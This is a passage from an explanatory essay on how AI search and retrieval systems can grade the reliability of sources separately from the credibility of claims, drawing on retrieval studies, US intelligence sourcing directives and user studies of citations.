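Economists call the human version of this mistake correlation neglect. In experiments published in 2019, Enke and Zimmermann found that people systematically double-count information that reaches them by several routes from a common source. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel showed in a 2003 model how such repetition can give someone influence unrelated to their accuracy.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil named a closely related effect the illusion of consensus, also in 2019. Their participants were as confident in a conclusion when several articles relied on one primary source as when the articles relied on different ones. This happened even right after participants had said that agreement among independent sources was more believable. GPT-5.5 made much the same mistake with the migraine trials. It could pick out the independent study but didn't apply the distinction when weighing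 the evidence.

The five newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested did better than this, and all gave a separate observation more weight than a repeated one. But the models' prompts contained little besides where each report came from, while the people were reading articles, so the comparison may be unfair to the people.

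## Ways to grade source and claim separately in AI answers

If a program removes two of three copied reports about the stroke drug, a model can't count one press release three times, but the model and the reader must still assess how credible the remaining report is. Developers can help when they choose which pages a system may search, when the system ranks its results, when it shows the answer, and when a source later turns out to be wrong. Measures at the earlier stages are the easiest to automate, but they evaluate only the source.

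### Searching only approved sources

A developer who distrusts the open web can limit a system to a collection that people have already vetted. Einarsson and colleagues tested this before Iceland's referendum by having Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once using only about 670 articles from the university's EU information service and once searching the web. Experts had written the articles and editors had approved them between 2011 and 2013. Five experts, all social science students with a background in European affairs, reviewed the answers.

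| | Approved articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, all reviews | 71% | 81% |
| Factually accurate, where it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable after minor edits, where it answered the question | 87% | 72% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

Restricting the collection cost a lot of coverage. Reviewers checked 179 questions in both modes, and web search answered 82 that the approved articles didn't, against 8 the other way round. But in 87% of the reviews that marked an approved-articles answer as not addressing the question, the system had admitted that its material was insufficient. That counts as a failure in the table, though it is what a careful person would say. When the articles did cover a question, the answers were at least as good as those from the web. (Those may have been easier questions.)

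The last row isn't a fair comparison because reviewers could flag an approved article only for being out of date, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. The study therefore doesn't show how much more trustworthy the approved articles were.

The flags for outdated articles show that vetting a source doesn't keep its claims true. An expert wrote each article and an editor approved it, but a claim about the EU that was true in 2012 may be false in 2026. On medical questions, an approved list would probably include the hospital and exclude the online shop, so it would let in the copied press release and keep out the shop's page, even if the shop correctly reported a large trial.

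Asking a model to prefer certain sites is a milder measure, but it had little effect in Iceland. Small technical changes can also alter which sites a system cites. The system never cited the public broadcaster in the main study, but cited it 50 times in each half of a side experiment with the same model and questions and a nearly identical prompt. The runs took place a few days apart and used different output formats. An audit of one version of a system may therefore reveal little about the next.

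### Ranking pages by type of source

A system can also favour good sources without excluding the others. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple way to do this:

score = similarity to the question × weight of the source type

They chose the weights by judgement: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

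Suppose a large trial found that the stroke drug has no benefit, but the search doesn't return the trial's own paper. The similarities in this example are invented, but the weights are theirs.

| Page | Claim about the drug | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government website that relays the hospital's page | Halves the risk | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Hospital page that copies the press release | Halves the risk | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
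| Pharmacist's blog about the large trial | No benefit | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Forum post | Cures strokes | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Similarity alone would rank the blog first and the government website last. The weights put the government website first and the hospital second. They move the forum post to last place, as intended, but they also drop the blog, which has the only correct claim, to third. A system that passes only the top two pages to the model would pass the government and hospital pages, which both repeat the same press release.

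With weights this far apart, a blog post that matched the question perfectly would score 0.50, less than a government page with a similarity of only 0.56.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried the method on ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which they had written themselves with false or misleading medical claims. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. This is a little odd, because the weights contain no information about a document's subject. Presumably the relevant documents in this small collection mostly came from highly weighted sources, which may not be true of other collections.

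The method was much less effective against misleading documents, which took 16 of the 50 top places before reranking and 14 after. For two of the ten questions, the number of misleading documents rose from one to two. One possible reason is that some of them were classed as user-generated, which gave them more weight than a sound page from an unknown source. Misleading documents falsely labelled as coming from a better type of source were even harder to keep out.

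Approved lists and source weights use only the letter of the two-part grade, so they can favor a claim graded A5 over one graded E1. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon concluded that a ranking also needs some check on the content.

### How US intelligence agencies describe their sources

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, Congress required US intelligence agencies to adopt common standards of analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, set out these standards in directives. Two of the directives cover much of what is missing from a link in an AI answer.

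ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs how analysts cite sources. Analysts mark citations with small numbers in the text, as many AI systems do, but they should cite "the most original source" in a form suitable for analysis, with an identifier that leads to exactly one document. They also add a source descriptor, a short account of factors that affect the source's quality, such as access, motives, bias, expertise and age. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to summarize the sources as a group, including which matter most and which meaningfully confirm or contradict one another.

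An analyst who followed these rules would cite the small study instead of the hospital's page. They would explain in the summary that the hospital, the newspaper and the pharmacy chain all relied on one press release.

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), deals mainly with the analyst's conclusions. Analysts express likelihood in words with fixed ranges, such as "likely" for 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%. Separately, they can state how confident they are in the basis for the judgement, given the quantity and quality of the sources and the reasoning. They must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

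This partly solves the problem with Samet's proposal to send a single probability. An analyst who also explains the uncertainty can show whether a "roughly even chance" reflects conflicting evidence, as with the battleship, or hardly any evidence, as with the weapons factory.

The directives don't separate source and claim completely. A source descriptor may cover the "accuracy and completeness" of the information as well as the source's access and motives, so it can mix both judgements. Most outsiders don't benefit from the rules, because agencies remove the sourcing information before they release a report publicly.

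According to Federal News Network, ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 for citing public and commercial data, including the output of AI tools. Pangea Research explains in a guide to the standard that if a data provider is not the original source, the citation should include who created the data, where it is hosted and what the provider changed.

Researchers are now trying to apply such standards to AI. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* considers how the US Air Force could verify that a model's summaries comply with Directive 203. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a collaboration between the National Security Agency and North Carolina State University (described in NC State's *AI Research for National Security*), has a project on retrieval-based systems. According to *Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), the project aims to convey uncertainty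 about the provenance and reliability of the retrieved documents and about the model's synthesis of them. A related design project, *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025), evaluated eight ways to mark uncertainty visually in AI summaries.

The laboratory's distinction is useful, but neither kind of uncertainty is quite the same as claim credibility, because a reliable source can be wrong even when the model summarises it correctly.

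### A two-part record for the stroke claim

The table illustrates how a system might record the two judgements about the stroke claim. Nobody has tested it as a product.

| Field | First answer | After a large trial finds no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The drug halves the risk of stroke | Unchanged |
| Relay cited | Hospital page, copied from a press release | Unchanged |
| Does the relay support the sentence? | Yes | Yes |
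| Origin | One small study | Unchanged |
| Source grade | F: the grader knows of no earlier work by this team | F |
| Claim grade | 3: fits some knowledge of similar drugs, without confirmation | 5: contradicted by better evidence |
| Independent lineages in favour | 1 | 1 |
| Independent lineages against | 0 | 1 |

The source grade applies to the research team, because the hospital only copied the claim. If the hospital's doctors had reanalysed the study's data, the record would need a second letter grade for them. The number of lineages stays at one however many sites repeat the press release.

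Most readers wouldn't know what F3 means, and they don't need to. The system could use the record to write a better sentence: "One small study found that this drug halves the risk of stroke, but no other team has repeated it." The link could lead to the grades and the reasons for them, for anyone who wants to check.

Software can hide the source's name from the model that grades the claim, and hide the claim from the model that grades the source. This gives it an advantage over the army captains who said they couldn't judge a source and a report independently, because an officer can't forget a source's name after reading it. The separation wouldn't be perfect, since a page's style or wording may reveal who published it.

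The system shouldn't then add the grades together. Ouyang and Narechania rated 1,517 references from nine AI systems from 1 to 4 on each of five qualities, including the authority of the source and the accuracy of its content. References from Alibaba's Qwen had the second-highest average for authority (3.22) and the lowest for accuracy (2.27). A total out of 20 hides that contrast. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the researchers automatically gave made-up and unreachable references the lowest mark for accuracy but judged their authority from whatever details were available.

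### Who would do the grading?

Human graders often disagree. In one test of the criteria in Directive 203, 15 people with experience of marking essays rated 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. They had two hours of training and a detailed scoring guide. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater's scores was 0.37, which counts as poor. Averaging the scores of three raters raised reliability to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90.

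The raters were not intelligence analysts, and they scored whole reports, so the test doesn't show how well people would agree on a letter and a number for one claim. They did complain, though, that the criterion on describing "quality and credibility of underlying sources, data, and methodologies" covered several things at once. Giving each judgement its own grade might reduce that problem. The test also measured only whether raters agreed, and a group can agree on a wrong grade.

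AI companies can't employ three people to grade every sentence, so a model would have to do most of the grading. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), GLM-4-Flash scored the credibility of whole documents and single statements from 0 to 10. Given one credible and one misleading document, it would score the credible one higher about 86% of the time. For single statements the figure was 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Stronger models would probably do better, but the result suggests that grading single claims may be harder to automate than judging a whole page.

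Averaging several automated graders may also help less than averaging several people, because repeated runs of one model tend to make the same errors.

Another objection is that most websites would get an F, because nobody has checked their record. That grade would be honest, and readers would have to rely mostly on the claim grade. But a system might treat F as a bad grade. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown sources a weight of 0.35, below blogs and user-generated posts. Many of Samet's captains seem to have made the same mistake by ranking F below E.

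Unknown sources also need a way to earn a grade. In a further experiment, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon let the system adjust its weights after each of the ten questions. The weight for government pages rose from 0.90 to 0.995, while those for blogs, user-generated content and unknown sources didn't change, because the system never placed such pages in its top five. A system that learns only from the sources it already favours will keep favouring them, so it would have to check some pages from unknown sources occasionally, without necessarily showing them to users.

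Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body and perhaps also for an AI company. Their own study shows how hard it is to be neutral. They acknowledge that people might suspect their reviewers, who specialised in EU affairs, of favouring the EU. The trusted sites in their prompt came from an Icelandic fact-checking project that itself uses AI.

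Proposals include having an independent group label sources and letting users choose which sites a search may use. User choice avoids a central authority, but someone who already believes a false claim could choose sites that repeat it. Independent labels seem better, especially if the graders publish their reasons. A publisher could then dispute a statement such as "copied from a press release", which is much easier to check than a grade of C with no explanation.

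### Would readers notice the grades?

The evidence on links is discouraging. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, participants hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references in every system. ChatGPT did best, with participants hovering over about 22% of references and clicking about 12%.

People may not notice a problem with a link even when they look at it. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants who saw references spent more time on their first answer and clicked more, but invalid links in that answer did not significantly change how much they trusted it.

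Ding and colleagues found somewhat better results. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, and people with five citations were more likely to check than people with one. People who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. This suggests they noticed the mismatch, though the people who checked may already have had doubts. A web address about an unrelated subject is also easier to spot than a dead link, which looks normal until someone clicks it.

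Adding a confidence rating to the answer may create new confusion. All eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One took it to mean that the answer was "100% accurate to what the source said", which is citation support. Another thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the facts, so she wouldn't need to.

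Labelling sources can also have side effects. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments, some with logical fallacies. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen, trust ratings averaged 3.69 for comments labelled as human-written and 2.71 for unlabelled comments. Fallacies slightly lowered people's confidence when comments had no label (from 3.90 to 3.79), but the drop wasn't statistically significant when comments had a label. This is only weak evidence that labels distract people from the argument, because the difference between the groups wasn't significant either.

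All this favours putting the important information in the sentence itself. A reader who never opens a link will still read "one small study". It also seems wise to put the state of the evidence before the name of the source, since a hurried reader may take in only a respected name. None of these experiments compared such sentences with ordinary citations, so it's uncertain how much they would help.

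### Recalling a withdrawn source

Grades go out of date. Suppose the journal retracts the small study because the researchers made up their data. The AI answer cites the hospital, whose page hasn't changed, so a system that looks only for citations to the retracted study will find nothing wrong. A proper recall would have several steps:

1. The journal publishes a notice that identifies the study and gives the reason, since an honest mistake and a fraud have different consequences for the team's other work.
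2. The system finds every page in its index that passes on the study's claim, including the hospital's.
3. It attaches the notice to each stored passage that contains the claim. A warning attached only to the page as a whole may not reach the model, because search systems split pages into passages.
4. It changes the grades and the number of lineages.
5. It finds earlier answers that relied on any of these pages, and warns the people who received them.

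The second step is the hardest. Academic papers usually list their references, but a web editor who copies a press release may not mention the study. The system can find such a page only if it already recorded where the page got its claim or recognises the claim from its details. Before the Iraq war, Defense HUMINT exposed a fabricator but failed to attach the warning even to his original report, which is easier than finding later copies of his claims.

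In the fourth step, the team's source grade would fall from F to E, and the number of lineages in favour from one to zero. The claim grade might stay at 3, because the grader based it on what doctors know about similar drugs, and this hasn't changed. But with no lineages left, nobody has measured the effect of this drug, so the system should drop the claim or report the retraction. A retraction doesn't prove that the drug has no effect.

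The directives cover some of what a recall needs but set out no procedure for one. Analysts must identify each source unambiguously in their citations, and agencies must keep the finished reports with their sourcing. ODNI generally requires agencies to keep a record of sources that may change or disappear, such as web pages, for at least one year. Under Directive 203, analysts must also explain how a major judgement differs from earlier published ones, so readers can see what changed and why.

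AI companies would often need to keep citation records for more than a year. The preprint about the invented disease bixonimania stayed online for 23 months before its server withdrew it. By then, a company that deleted its records after a year could no longer have found the earliest answers that relied on the preprint. The records would also have to include every page the model used, because users often see links to only some of them.

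The system should keep the retraction notice searchable, so that a question about the drug brings up the notice along with any remaining copies of the claim. Deleting the withdrawn page from the index isn't enough, because the model may have learned the claim in training and the next search may turn up another copy.

To warn people about past answers, the company would have to keep a record of who asked about which drug, perhaps for years, and some users would rather miss a correction than have their medical questions stored. As a compromise, it could show the warning when someone reopens a saved conversation, but that wouldn't reach anyone who had already pasted the answer into another document.
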